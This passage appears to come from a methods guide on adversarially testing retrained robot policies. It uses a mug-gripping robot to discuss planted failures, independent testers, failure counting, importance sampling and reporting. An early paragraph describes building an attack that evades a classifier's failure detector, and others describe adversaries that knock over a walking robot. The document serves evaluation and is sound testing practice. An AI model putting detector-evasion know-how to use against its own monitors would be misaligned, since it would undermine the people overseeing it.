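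Suppose the handle has three features, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the team sets r to 0.25. If the secret mug isn't close to the limits of these ranges, about 6.5% of all mugs slip more than usual. The team then adjusts c so that only mugs within 0.025 of the secret mug fall, or about one mug in 15,000. A random sample of 2,000 mugs has a 12% chance of including one of these. If the guided search finds the planted failure in eight runs out of ten, it is much better than random sampling. The team should repeat the test with several secret mugs, since one may lie near the search's starting point.

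Some robots also have a monitor that stops them when something looks wrong. Zimmermann and colleagues use two tests for attacks on classifiers that have a similar detector. The regular test requires the attack to find a planted failure that the detector misses, and the inverted test requires one that the detector catches. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one test by luck but is unlikely to pass both. When one published attack failed both, the researchers built a new one that took the detector into account. It nearly always passed, and it cut the defence's accuracy from a reported 99% to below 12%. A robot team can run the same tests by checking that the search can find planted drops that don't trigger the monitor, and then ones that do.

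Zimmermann and colleagues advise developers to build their own version of the test, since theirs suits only certain classifiers. In any version, the team should run the planted policy and the real one with the same script, changing only the policy file. Otherwise, the search could pass the test and then run on the real policy with the wrong bounds, or on an old checkpoint.

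## Using testers who did not take part in the training

A search program can change only what its designers made adjustable. For the gripper, that might be handle shape, wetness and lighting. A person who has never seen this list might drape a tea towel over the handle or half fill the mug, so that its weight shifts during the lift. They might also question the definition of failure. If the gripper tilts a full mug and spills the tea, the rollout still counts as a success under a rule based only on how high the mug rose and how long the grip held.

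Outside testers also have no stake in whether the policy passes. Testers must decide how long to tune a search, whether to investigate an odd rollout and whether a slip counts as a drop. Developers with a release date have an incentive to make these decisions in the policy's favour, and may do so without meaning to.

NASA runs a programme of outside testing called independent verification and validation. The agency says that major projects such as the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station still had undiscovered problems well into operation, although its best engineers had worked on them. It credits new tools and new perspectives with finding such problems. NASA is judging its own programme here, but its account fits the idea that experts can overlook things in a system they know well.

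### How independent the testers should be

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) distinguishes three kinds of independence for testers. Technical independence means that the testers took no part in development, form their own view of the problem and use their own tools. Managerial independence means that they decide what to test, how and when. Financial independence means that the developers do not control the testers' budget, so they cannot cut it when a deadline approaches.

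Robot testers will usually have to share the developers' simulator. The Council accepts shared tools where a second set is impractical, but wants testers to run extra checks on them, so that the tools don't hide errors. The gripper's testers could measure the force needed to slide a wet mug out of the real fingers, then compare it with the simulated force.

The US Navy achieved all three kinds in its Trident submarine programme, where one naval laboratory developed the software and a separate one tested it. Testers who work for the same company but report to a different manager cost less and already know the system. However, the Council warns that they may overlook the same things as the developers because they share a company culture. If testers also report to the developers' manager, peer pressure may lead them to approve the group's mistakes.

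The US Air Force told the Council that testers' findings take longer to reach developers the further the testers are from the developers' daily work. This delay matters less in a held-out search, because the testers have to keep their findings from the trainers until the search is over.

NASA's *IV&V Overview* lists the same three kinds of independence. The agency funds its testing programme centrally, although individual projects can also pay for services.

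UL 4600 is a safety standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*. It calls for both self-assessment and independent assessment, but the independent assessor may work for the developer, as one of the standard's main contributors explains in *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The assessor mainly audits whether the safety case, the developer's argument that the machine is safe, is complete and traceable, so an independent assessment need not include an independent search for failures. ISO 26262, a standard for electronics in cars, requires more independence where the risk is higher, according to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electronics industry's association.

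DARPA, the US military's research agency, planned a stricter separation for its programme on defending AI models against attacks. Its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), barred organisations that developed defences from also building the test platform, and assigned a government evaluator to design the scenarios and run the tests. One of the programme's measures was how much accuracy a defended model loses under attack. The call warns that this loss can be small simply because the attack was weak, which is a good reason not to let developers choose the attack.

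DARPA's GARD program relied on published attacks and promised the defence teams ample notice of the scenarios. Neither rule suits a held-out search, because the gripper's testers should be free to invent attacks and the trainers shouldn't know which ones to expect. A robot team could still copy GARD's shared test platform, Armory, which lets several groups run the same tests. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception* describes Armory, which is now public.

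MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, imitates the behaviour of known attackers to test cybersecurity products that vendors submit voluntarily. A similar service for robot policies would give small laboratories access to outside testers, but developers who expect a bad result could choose not to take part.

### The brief, the money and the final say

Someone outside the training team should write the testers' brief. It should contain the task, the perturbation bounds, the definition of failure, the search budget and the claim under test. It shouldn't include the developers' opinion of where the policy is strong, which could steer the testers away from those areas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the make-up of a testing team and the instructions given to its members can significantly change what they find, so the brief should be kept with the results.

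The testers need a copy of the frozen policy that they can run on their own computers. If they use a server that the trainers maintain, the trainers can see which mugs they try. Until their report is final, the testers tell the trainers nothing about failures, near misses or families that turned out to be harmless. But if a failure endangers someone who is already using the robot, the testers should report it at once to a person who can stop the robot, even though that failure can no longer serve as a held-out test.

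Some of the testers' best ideas will fall outside the bounds of the test plan. For example, the plan doesn't include a mug with a tea towel over its handle, so a robot that drops one doesn't disprove the written claim. The testers should list such failures separately, because they may matter more in a kitchen than any failure within the bounds.

Testers should receive the same fee whether or not they find a failure. A bonus for each failure encourages them to submit many versions of one that is easy to find. *STAR* (2024), a paper on testing language models, warns that testers already tend to favor familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that rewarding easily identifiable harms can make this worse. If the team pays a bonus, it should pay one for each new failure mode.

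A third person, who neither trained nor tested the policy, decides whether a reported failure is real, because the trainers have a reason to reject failures and the testers have a reason to accept them. This judge applies the written definition of failure to new rollouts without knowing who made the report.

A small laboratory can do most of this without hiring a company. It could ask two people from another project to test the policy for a fixed number of days, under a different supervisor and with a budget that the trainers can't reduce.

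### Blind and informed teams

A blind team gets only the brief and a policy it can run. An informed team also gets the retraining method, the training logs, the old failures and the network's weights. Both teams count as held-out testers if none of their members helped produce the training failures.

A confirmed failure within the bounds is real whichever team found it. The combination of results also shows how hard it was to find.

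| | Informed team finds a failure | Informed team finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Blind team finds a failure | People can find weaknesses without inside knowledge | The informed team may have concentrated too much on the old failures |
| Blind team finds nothing | The weakness is real but may be hard to find without inside knowledge | The best result for the policy, if both teams can find known weaknesses |

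If only one team searches and finds nothing, the result is stronger evidence when the team was informed, because it could target gaps in the training. A blind team may have spent its time on situations the policy had practised. But it isn't influenced by the old failures, so it is more likely to try something unrelated to them, such as the tea towel.

The same people can search first without the training records and then with them. They can't do it in the opposite order, because they can't forget what they have read. After two days, they hand in their findings, receive the records and search for another two days. This costs less than hiring two teams, but the second search isn't independent of the first.

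### What human testers have found

Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to try to knock over the simulated four-legged robot from their first push experiment. The volunteers used joysticks to push its body, within the same 100-newton limit, and to override its sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes after learning the controls, and only three of the 100 made the robot fall.

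For comparison, the researchers trained an adversary under similar limits. It received no readings from the robot's joints, because the volunteers saw only a display, and it could change its attack only five times a second. It made the robot fall after 1.38 seconds on average, while the three successful volunteers took 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds.

If a tester has a 3% chance of finding this weakness, five independent testers all miss it with probability

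$$0.97^{5} \approx 0.86$$

Suppose the developers think beforehand that a policy is as likely as not to have such a weakness. After five of these testers find nothing, the developers should still put the chance at 46%. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the number of testers n must satisfy

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.97} \approx 98.4$$

The team would therefore need 99 testers. This number is uncertain, because three successes among 100 people are compatible with a true rate from 0.6% to 8.5%. The team would need 34 testers at the highest rate and about 480 at the lowest.

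Together, the 99 testers would spend only about eight hours on their attacks. If success is mostly luck, with the same small chance in every five minutes, one person working for a day would do as well as all 99. If instead only three people in 100 have the skill, the others could continue all day without success. We can't tell from the experiment which is closer to the truth. People also learn with practice, so a few testers with several days each are probably better than many testers with five minutes each.

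The comparison was unequal, since a learned adversary trains on far more attempts than a person can make in five minutes. But the volunteers had an easy target, a simple policy that had never been trained with random pushes or retrained on attacks. A retrained policy would probably be harder to knock over.

People were also worse than the search at finding harmful movements when He and colleagues studied their itch-scratching robot. That search produces a frontier, which shows the most harm it found at each level of natural human movement. Eight novices used the robot in virtual reality after watching three normal interactions. An expert, who was one of the researchers, then tried to make the robot collide with the person. Nothing the novices or the expert did went beyond the frontier, as the search had found equally natural movements that led to more harm.

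This is weak evidence about how well people can search, because nobody asked the novices to make the robot fail. Only one researcher tried to, on two policies for one task. The naturalness score came from a model trained on simulated people, so the model could rate an ordinary human movement as unnatural if the simulated people never moved that way. However, He et al. asked 15 other novices to compare movements with similar scores, and the novices mostly saw little difference in how natural the movements were.

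The expert found that simply extending an arm sent one of the policies into an unstable rotation. Developers can understand that description more easily than a list of joint angles. The expert also found that policy easier to break, which agreed with the ranking from the search.

With language models, people did better than the automated search in Nasr and colleagues' competition. One likely reason is that people can write and revise a prompt at their own pace, but have to push a walking robot at exactly the right moment.

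When testing robots, it is probably best for people to choose the situation and for a program to tune its details. A tester might suggest a half-full mug of tea, and a search could then find the amount of tea and the lifting speed at which the gripper drops the mug. DARPA's *SABER Proposer Day Presentation* (2025) sets out a related hypothesis for military AI, that a testing team with specialised attack tools can assess a system more effectively than a team without them.

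Human testers need a positive control too. The team can give them a policy with a known weakness, such as the walking policy that trained only with pushes from the left, and record how many find it and how long they take. Each person can take this test only once, because afterwards they know where to look. If none of them finds the weakness, their failure to find one in the retrained policy is weak evidence that it has none.

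### Separate teams can miss the same things

A second team of testers helps less if it overlooks the same failures as the first. The best-known test of whether separate teams overlook different things comes from software engineering. Some safety systems run several programs, written separately for the same job, and follow the majority. This works well only if the programs rarely fail on the same input.

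Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work among themselves. They ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

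Each program was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. Given these individual failure rates, at least two programs should have failed together on about 127 inputs if their failures were independent. At least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. Students at different universities made the same mistakes, and all the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Experience didn't prevent shared mistakes either, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared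 several faults with others.

Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people get them wrong in the same way. Another possibility is that ordinary testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. They caution that their result may not carry over to other programs. Supporters of the technique criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption for systems that must almost never fail.

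Searching for a robot's failures is a different task from writing a program, so we can't apply the factor of ten to testers. But two teams of robotics engineers may well share blind spots too. Both might try thick handles and poor light but overlook the tea towel. The gripper team should therefore choose testers with different experience, such as a robotics engineer and someone who has worked in a café, rather than just testers who have never met.

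### Estimating what both teams missed

The overlap between two teams' findings gives a rough estimate of how many failure modes neither has found. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They catch, mark and release some, then check how many in a second catch have marks. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's use for estimating undiscovered software faults to 1992.

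Suppose two teams test the same frozen gripper policy. The first finds 12 failure modes, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 12. If it found half of all the failure modes, its 10 imply a total of 20. Chapman's formula corrects this estimate for small numbers:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1)}{m + 1} - 1 = \frac{13 \times 11}{7} - 1 \approx 19$$

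n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of failure modes each team found, and m is the number both found. Together, the teams found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16, so about three remain. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 16 to about 40, so the estimate is very rough even if its assumptions hold.

The main assumption is that the second team is no more likely to find a failure mode that the first team found than one it missed. If both teams think alike, their lists overlap too much and the estimate is too low. If the gripper had another twenty failure modes that neither team would ever think of, the two lists would be the same and the formula would still give 19.

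The formula can also overestimate the number of failure modes. If one team concentrates on handles and the other on wet surfaces, they might still find 12 and 10 failure modes but share only two, and the formula would then give about 47. An informed team and a blind team would probably look in different places, so two blind teams with the same brief are a better choice for this calculation.

In practice, the estimates are usually too low. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* used real software engineering data to compare estimates from several versions of the method with the actual number of defects. The underestimates were largest with fewer than four inspectors. The gripper team should therefore read the result as "probably at least three more" and never use a large overlap as evidence that the testers have found everything.

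A team with four testers can have each one search alone and keep a separate list, instead of pairing them up. Versions of the method for more than two lists can then use all four lists, and the testers can't talk each other out of unusual ideas.

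## Checking, grouping and counting the failures found

If a fresh search of the retrained gripper policy finds sixty dropped mugs, the policy may have fewer than sixty weaknesses. The team should first rerun every mug with new seeds, because a search tends to keep rollouts in which the policy was unlucky. Of the mugs recorded as dropped again, some may be impossible to lift, some may fall only because of a simulator error, and some may never turn up in a kitchen. If the scoring program is wrong, some may not have fallen at all.

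### Impossible tasks

A reference solver can show that a task was possible by completing it once. The solver can be a planning program that knows exactly where everything is, a different policy, or a person who controls the arm remotely. If the solver fails too, the task may be impossible or the solver may not be good enough, so the team should list the case as unresolved instead of deleting it.

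ManiGuard, a simulated benchmark built by Peng and colleagues, shows how a solver can help establish whether a policy is to blame for its failures. In two of the benchmark's six groups of household tasks, no fine-tuned VLA completed even 2% of its attempts without breaking a safety rule, such as not dropping anything. The policies are at fault, because the training data contain 40 safe, successful demonstrations of every basic task, produced by a motion planner or a person. Peng and colleagues also replace any starting scene that already breaks a safety rule with another of the same kind.

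Q-DEG's rule of scoring an environment as zero if all four attempts fail suits training, which needs successes to imitate, but it would hide the worst cases in a test. If the policy's true failure rate in an environment is p, the average score is

$$p - p^{4}$$

because the rule removes the cases in which all four attempts fail, which happen with probability p⁴. The score is highest, at 0.47, for an environment where the policy fails 63% of the time. An environment with a 95% failure rate gets about 0.14, the same as one with a 14% failure rate. One where the policy always fails gets zero, the same as one where it never fails.

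Counting only environments with both a failure and a success can reverse a ranking. When Zhao and colleagues sampled environments evenly over the whole permitted range, they found on average 179 such environments for π0.5, 29 for OpenVLA-OFT and none for π0-FAST. Read as failure counts, these numbers would make π0-FAST look the most robust, although it failed almost everywhere. A test should use the plain failure rate. It should also give the reference solver the environments where every attempt failed before any others, because these may be the worst weaknesses.

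### Failures that exist only in the simulator

A simulated mug may slip out of fingers that would hold a real one. Running the same situation in a second simulator with a different physics program is a good check. If the mug falls in both, an error peculiar to one program is unlikely to be the cause. If it falls in only one, the team needs to test the grasp on a real mug. An easier first check is to halve the simulator's time step, since a failure that then disappears was probably a numerical error.

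Peng and colleagues measured how well simulated results match physical ones. They tested their three strongest fine-tuned VLAs in four simulated settings and in roughly matching scenes built for a real arm. This gave twelve pairs of results, each based on 30 simulated and 30 physical rollouts. The correlation between simulated and physical rates was 0.91 for task success, 0.88 for safe success and only 0.09 for safety violations.

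With only twelve pairs, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, so we can't conclude that the violation rates are unrelated. Part of the mismatch may also come from the scoring, because an operator judged the physical rollouts while a program judged the simulated ones from exact positions and contacts. The same kinds of accident did occur in simulation and on the real arm. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening a drawer in both settings. Simulation is therefore a reasonable way for the gripper team to find possible failures, but a poor basis for estimating how often they will happen.

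Some failures can't be repeated on hardware. Shi and colleagues could feed false orientation readings and harmful speed commands to their real walking robot, but they left out the pushes because they couldn't reproduce them accurately. They also stopped the robot just before it fell, to avoid damaging it.

### Unrealistic situations

A situation can stay within every perturbation bound and still never occur in practice. When Shi and colleagues first trained an adversary to distort a walking robot's orientation readings, the error it added jumped back and forth between its extremes. The error in recordings from the real robot rarely did this. To make the adversary's output smoother, they penalized large weights in its network and limited the change in each 0.02-second step to a tenth of the maximum value. The smoother attack still made the robot fall, so the failure did not depend on the unrealistic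 jumps.

The gripper team can set a similar naturalness limit, for instance by measuring a few hundred real mugs and excluding handles unlike any of them. It has to set the limit before the search, because afterwards the team may be tempted to call an embarrassing failure unrealistic. The instruction must also fit the scene after the search changes it. If a search moves a bowl away from a plate, a robot told to pick up the bowl next to the plate has no correct action. A repair program like Q-DEG's prevents such mismatches.

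### Wrong success labels

In simulation, a program can usually read off whether the mug rose. On a real robot, someone has to watch, and many teams now give this job to a vision-language model, which takes the instruction and a recording and labels the attempt a success or a failure. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such models on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources. It scored them by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model labels correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

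The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. Models were fairly reliable when they only had to identify which object had moved. On assembly tasks, where the outcome depends on whether two parts are in contact, none scored above 0.60. When the recording was unclear, the models tended to report a success, and longer reasoning didn't correct this. Models trained specifically to detect robot failures did worse than every general-purpose model except the smallest. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

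Two attempts to improve the verdicts helped only a little. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78. Cropping the picture to the part that decides the outcome raised Gemini's score by 2.3 points, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong.

An accuracy of 0.77 is too low for counting rare failures. Suppose a model correctly labels 84% of successes and 70% of failures, and the gripper drops 50 mugs in 1,000 attempts. The model labels 35 of the 50 drops correctly, but it also labels 152 of the 950 successful lifts as drops. The measured failure rate is then 18.7% instead of 5%, and fewer than one in five of the reported failures is real. A guided search makes this worse because, if it is rewarded for every reported failure, it can drift towards situations the model mislabels, such as a mug half hidden behind the gripper.

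People should therefore review every reported failure and a random sample of the reported successes, since the models miss failures too. The reviewers shouldn't know which policy they are watching. They should also check how the robot succeeded, because in Peng and colleagues' tests, between 6% and 21% of each fine-tuned policy's successful rollouts broke a safety rule.

### From failures to failure modes

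Suppose 40 of the 60 mugs pass these checks. In 31 of them the handle bulges at the top, in eight it is very thin, and in one it sits too close to the mug's body. The number of mugs in each of these three failure modes depends mostly on how the search works. An algorithm that stays close to its first failure can produce hundreds of mugs with bulging handles without finding another failure mode. The one mug whose handle is too close to the body may matter as much in a kitchen as the other 39.

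To find the cause of a drop, the team can return the mug's features to normal one at a time. Two failures belong to the same mode if restoring the same feature fixes both. Sometimes restoring either of two features, such as the bulge or the wet surface, fixes the drop, which means the drop needs both and their combination is a separate mode. Testing three features takes about 60 rollouts per mug, so the team may want to test a few mugs from each apparent group instead of all forty.

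Software can do a first sort of the failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that separates erratic failures, in which the policy's actions become inconsistent over time, from failures in which the robot acts consistently but makes no progress. According to the paper, these two categories may not cover every failure. They also describe the robot's behavior rather than its cause, so failures caused by a thin handle and by a bulging one could both be classed as erratic. Q-DEG's grid counts only the worst environment in each cell, which stops near-copies from inflating the total. Its cells have a similar limitation, though, because they reflect network activity, and one physical cause may be spread over many of them.

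The number of modes also depends on how finely people divide the failures. Someone could split the bulging handles into round and square and report four modes instead of three. This would change any estimate of undiscovered modes based on the overlap between testers. The team should write down its grouping rule before the search, and two people should apply it separately without knowing which policy or search produced each failure.

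### What a clean random test proves

The team needs random trials to estimate how often the gripper will drop a mug in use, because neither the number of failure modes nor the share of search rollouts that failed measures that rate.

The highest failure rate that would still give n independent trials without a failure 5% of the time is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%. This bound applies only to situations drawn the same way as the test situations.

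The random-push tests of Shi and colleagues illustrate this restriction. The pushes never made the walking robot fall, although a learned adversary always did. The tests used four kinds of push: a constant push, a push that changed every two seconds, a push of maximum force in a direction that changed every two seconds, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds.

Both results are correct. The random tests show that the robot falls in fewer than 0.3% of trials when pushes come at random in one of these four ways, but the adversary chose each push after observing how the robot was moving, so that the effects added up. A similar adversary, which could change its push five times a second, needed 1.38 seconds on average to make the robot fall, or about seven pushes. None of the four random tests could have produced seven different pushes in that time, however many trials the researchers had run.

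Even a random test with faster changes would probably have missed the weakness. Suppose the robot falls only if each of seven pushes in a row comes from a specific quarter of the possible directions. The chance of such a sequence is (1/4)⁷, or about one in 16,000, so 1,000 trials would have only a 6% chance of revealing the weakness.

Neither result gives the failure rate in use. If real pushes resemble the random ones, the robot will rarely fall. But a person who grabs the robot to steady it and keeps correcting as it moves is responding to its motion, much as the adversary did. To estimate the failure rate, the team would need to know how often people do this.

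### Weighting failures by how often they occur

If the team knows how common a difficult situation is, it can test that situation heavily and still estimate the overall failure rate. Suppose 0.1% of the mugs the gripper will encounter have a bulging handle. The team tests the gripper on 100 of these mugs, drawn at random, and it drops 30. Bulging handles then add 0.001 × 0.30 = 0.0003 to the failure rate, or 3 drops in every 10,000 uses.

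The team also tests 100 of the other mugs, and the gripper lifts them all. By the formula above, its failure rate on the other mugs could still be about 3%, or 300 drops in 10,000 uses. The overall rate could therefore be a hundred times what the bulging handles contribute. Testing more bulging handles would hardly narrow this range. To show that the other mugs add no more than 3 drops in 10,000 uses, the team would need about 10,000 lifts of those mugs without a drop.

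The 100 bulging mugs have to be a random sample of such mugs. If the team used the ones the search returned, the 30% figure would be too high, because the search looked for the worst cases.

Importance sampling extends this calculation to any number of situations. With n situations drawn from a test distribution q that favours difficult ones, the estimate is

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,c_i, \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

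Here p(x) is the probability of situation x in use, q(x) is its probability in the test, and cᵢ is 1 if the policy fails in trial i and 0 otherwise. In the mug example, half of the 200 trials used mugs with bulging handles, so each failure with one of those mugs has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The 30 drops give 30 × 0.002/200 = 0.0003, as before. A failure with an ordinary mug has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, so a single one would add about 2/200 and raise the estimate from 0.03% to about 1.03%.

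The estimate is right on average for any q that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing. But a poor q makes it vary enormously from one test to the next. The best choice, according to Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, is

$$q^{*}(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

where f(x) is the policy's probability of failure in situation x. If two situations are equally common in use and the policy fails four times as often in one of them, that one should get twice as many trials.

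But nobody knows f. Uesato and colleagues studied a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing, and the typical trained policy fell only once in about 110,000 attempts. Training the policy had taken about 300,000 attempts, so learning f from its falls would have taken far longer than the training itself. They solved this by training a failure predictor on records from earlier in training, when the policy was weaker and fell more often.

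For the median of five humanoid policies, random testing needed about 110,000 attempts to find one fall, while a search guided by the predictor needed 33. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 510,000 attempts with random testing and 15,000 with importance sampling. When the researchers replayed the situations that had caused falls during training, one of the five policies no longer fell in any of them, although it still fell in other situations.

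### What retraining does to a failure predictor

A predictor trained on weaker policies is useful only if the final policy fails in related ways. It has to predict the relative difficulty of situations, not how often the policy fails, so q* stays the same if training makes the policy ten times as reliable in every situation. But retraining on the failures found is meant to remove some failures and leave the rest, which changes which situations are difficult.

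Suppose the old predictor rates thick handles as risky and thin ones as safe. After retraining, the gripper lifts every mug with a thick handle but drops 20% of those with thin handles. Thin-handled mugs make up 1% of use, so the true failure rate is 0.2%. Guided by the old predictor, the test picks a thin handle only once in 10,000 rollouts, so each of these failures has a weight of 100. The estimate is correct on average, but in a test of 1,000 rollouts it is zero 98% of the time, so almost every team that ran the test would conclude that the policy was perfect. The other 2% of the time, the estimate is 10% or more.

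Part of the remedy is to draw some of the situations directly from p. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to bound the weights. If the gripper team draws half of its situations from p, no weight can exceed 2. The same 1,000 rollouts then have a 64% chance of including at least one drop of a thin-handled mug, and each such drop adds only about 0.2% to the estimate. As a similar precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running a random test alongside and using its result if it finds several failures.

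The other part is to retrain the predictor. *FIERCE* (2026), which uses predicted failures to train robot policies, treats whether such predictions stay accurate after a policy changes as an open empirical question. In *RoboCoEvo*, one round of retraining made the failure detectors much less accurate. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the new policy after each round of retraining and used the results to update their predictor. Some of their experiments used a simulated four-legged robot on bumpy ground. After six rounds, its failure rate, estimated by importance sampling, had fallen from 3.58 to 1.47 per 10,000 rollouts.

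However, the same predictor chose the training situations, decided during each rollout whether the original or the retrained policy should control the robot, and chose the final test situations. If it wrongly rated some kind of ground as safe, the robot would rarely have visited that ground in either training or the test. For a held-out test, someone on the sealed side should train a separate predictor on new rollouts of the retrained policy, then estimate the failure rate from another set of rollouts.

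Unequal weights also make a test less informative than its size suggests. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of trials, n, if all the weights are the same. He and colleagues also tested a real arm that put a banana on a plate. Their 50 trials had an effective sample size of 12.44, because a few trials had most of the total weight. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72%, but the 95% interval for the second figure runs from 1.3% to 6.6%.

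### Comparing the base and retrained policies

A fair comparison uses the same search budget and the same failure checks for both policies. If reviewers remove simulator errors from the retrained policy's failures but accept the base policy's list unchecked, the retrained policy will look better than it is.

The team should also check that the retrained policy still attempts the task, because a policy can avoid failures by doing nothing. Peng and colleagues therefore recorded how often each policy touched any of the objects in its task. Before fine-tuning, π0.5 touched an object in 41% of rollouts and broke a safety rule in 54% of those. Afterwards, it touched an object in 84% of rollouts and broke a rule in 21% of those. The policy had become much safer when it acted, but its overall violation rate fell only from 22.3% to 17.5% because it acted about twice as often. For another VLA, SmolVLA,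 the overall rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3%, although it too had become safer when it acted.

Both policies should face the same situations, with the same seeds where possible. Pairs in which both succeed or both fail don't show which policy is better, so the comparison depends on the pairs in which only one succeeds. He et al. tested a VLA on 1,000 paired episodes of two-armed manipulation, and their method reduced its failures from 144 to 133. If the two sets of episodes had been unrelated, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about half the time. But the episodes were paired, and the new system repaired 19 failures and caused 8 new ones. McNemar's test, which needs only these two counts, shows that a split at least this uneven would occur only 5% of the time if repairs and new failures were equally likely.

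Pairing also reveals new failures that an average hides. In the test of the four-legged robot, the new system succeeded in 681 rollouts where the original policy had failed, but failed in 335 where the original had succeeded, or about one new failure for every two repairs. This ratio may differ in actual use because the predictor chose the situations tested.

The gripper team needs to test both policies on the same two sets of mugs and compare the results mug by mug. The first set is a random sample, which can show a difference in the failure rate. The second combines the confirmed failures from both policies' searches, because using only the base policy's failures would unfairly favor the retrained policy. On a real arm, the policies should take turns, as in the hardware trials of Zhao and colleagues, so that a change in the light or a loose screw affects both.

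Testing on randomly chosen mugs may not show which of two good policies is better. When Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of their humanoid policy, 36 never fell during the random test, so it could not rank them. The researchers then used importance sampling, which revealed falls among the weaker versions and led them to a policy at least three times as robust as the one chosen by random testing.

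If the result is close, the team can add trials only under a stopping rule chosen in advance, such as the one in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* That rule assumes that every trial is an independent draw from the same distribution. Trials on randomly chosen mugs meet this assumption, but rollouts within a search don't, because the choice of each mug depends on the results of earlier rollouts.

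To compare search results, the team should therefore treat each complete search as one observation, because a search can record the same discovery many times. Suppose the team runs five searches of 2,000 rollouts on each policy. Every search of the base policy finds about 60 failures. Four searches of the retrained policy find none, but the fifth comes across a thin handle, stays near it and records 400 failures. The retrained policy looks worse if the team counts rollouts, with 400 failures in 10,000 compared with 300, and a standard test would put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at about 0.01%. But those 400 failures are all one discovery. All five searches found failures in the base policy and only one did in the retrained policy, a difference that favours the retrained policy and has a probability of 4.8% under Fisher's exact test.

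Even a clear difference applies only to these two policies. Supporting a claim about the retraining method requires several retrained copies, because training is also partly random. In Uesato and colleagues' driving experiment, five separately evaluated policies crashed at rates ranging from about once in 200 attempts to once in 2,700.

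## How to report the results

A success rate of 97% on difficult mugs means little unless readers know whether the policy trained on those mugs. Robot papers often leave out even simpler facts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, found that 89 of 113 papers included experiments on a real robot, and 19 of those 89 didn't report how many attempts the robot made.

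*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) lists what to report for an ordinary robot test: the definition of success, the number of attempts in each condition, when the tests took place, and how the starting conditions relate to those in training. For adversarial tests, the checklist by Carlini and colleagues adds the attacker's knowledge, the perturbation bounds and the settings of every attack. If the policy was retrained on its failures, the report also needs to state what the training and the test had in common.

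### A template

| Entry | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Checksum, base policy, training data and method, surrounding software | The results apply only to this system |
| Withheld and shared | Algorithms, seeds, families and testers kept out of training; anything both sides used | Readers can judge how independent the search was |
| Testers' knowledge | What the testers knew about the training, and whether they knew which policy they were running | Knowledge of the training helps a search, but knowing which policy is running can bias the scoring |
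| Task and bounds | Definition of failure, time limit, largest change of each kind in physical units | Small differences here can change the result |
| Budgets | Planned and actual rollouts or tester hours for each policy | A short search may find nothing |
| Number of runs | Rollouts per situation, seeds per search, retrained copies | Each shows the effect of a different source of chance |
| Failures by mode | Failures reported, rejected and confirmed, with reasons, grouped by cause | One failure mode can produce hundreds of failures |
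| Controls | How often each search finds a known weakness | A weak search may miss failures |
| Normal tasks | Successes and attempts before and after retraining | Retraining can damage ordinary performance |
| Hardware | Failures tried on the real robot, and how many recurred | Some failures exist only in the simulator |
| Earlier rounds | Every earlier search, and what the trainers learned from it | Results that reach the trainers can influence training |

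The surrounding software is part of the first entry because it can change the results as much as the policy does. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) collected results for GPT-6 Astra, a general AI model from OpenAI, on a simulated robot benchmark called RoboDojo. Success rates ranged from 22% to 85%, depending on the control software and the test rules. Another system had a 47.1% success rate on the same benchmark, but 97 of its 99 successes came after the normal step limit. With the limit enforced, its success rate was 1.0%.

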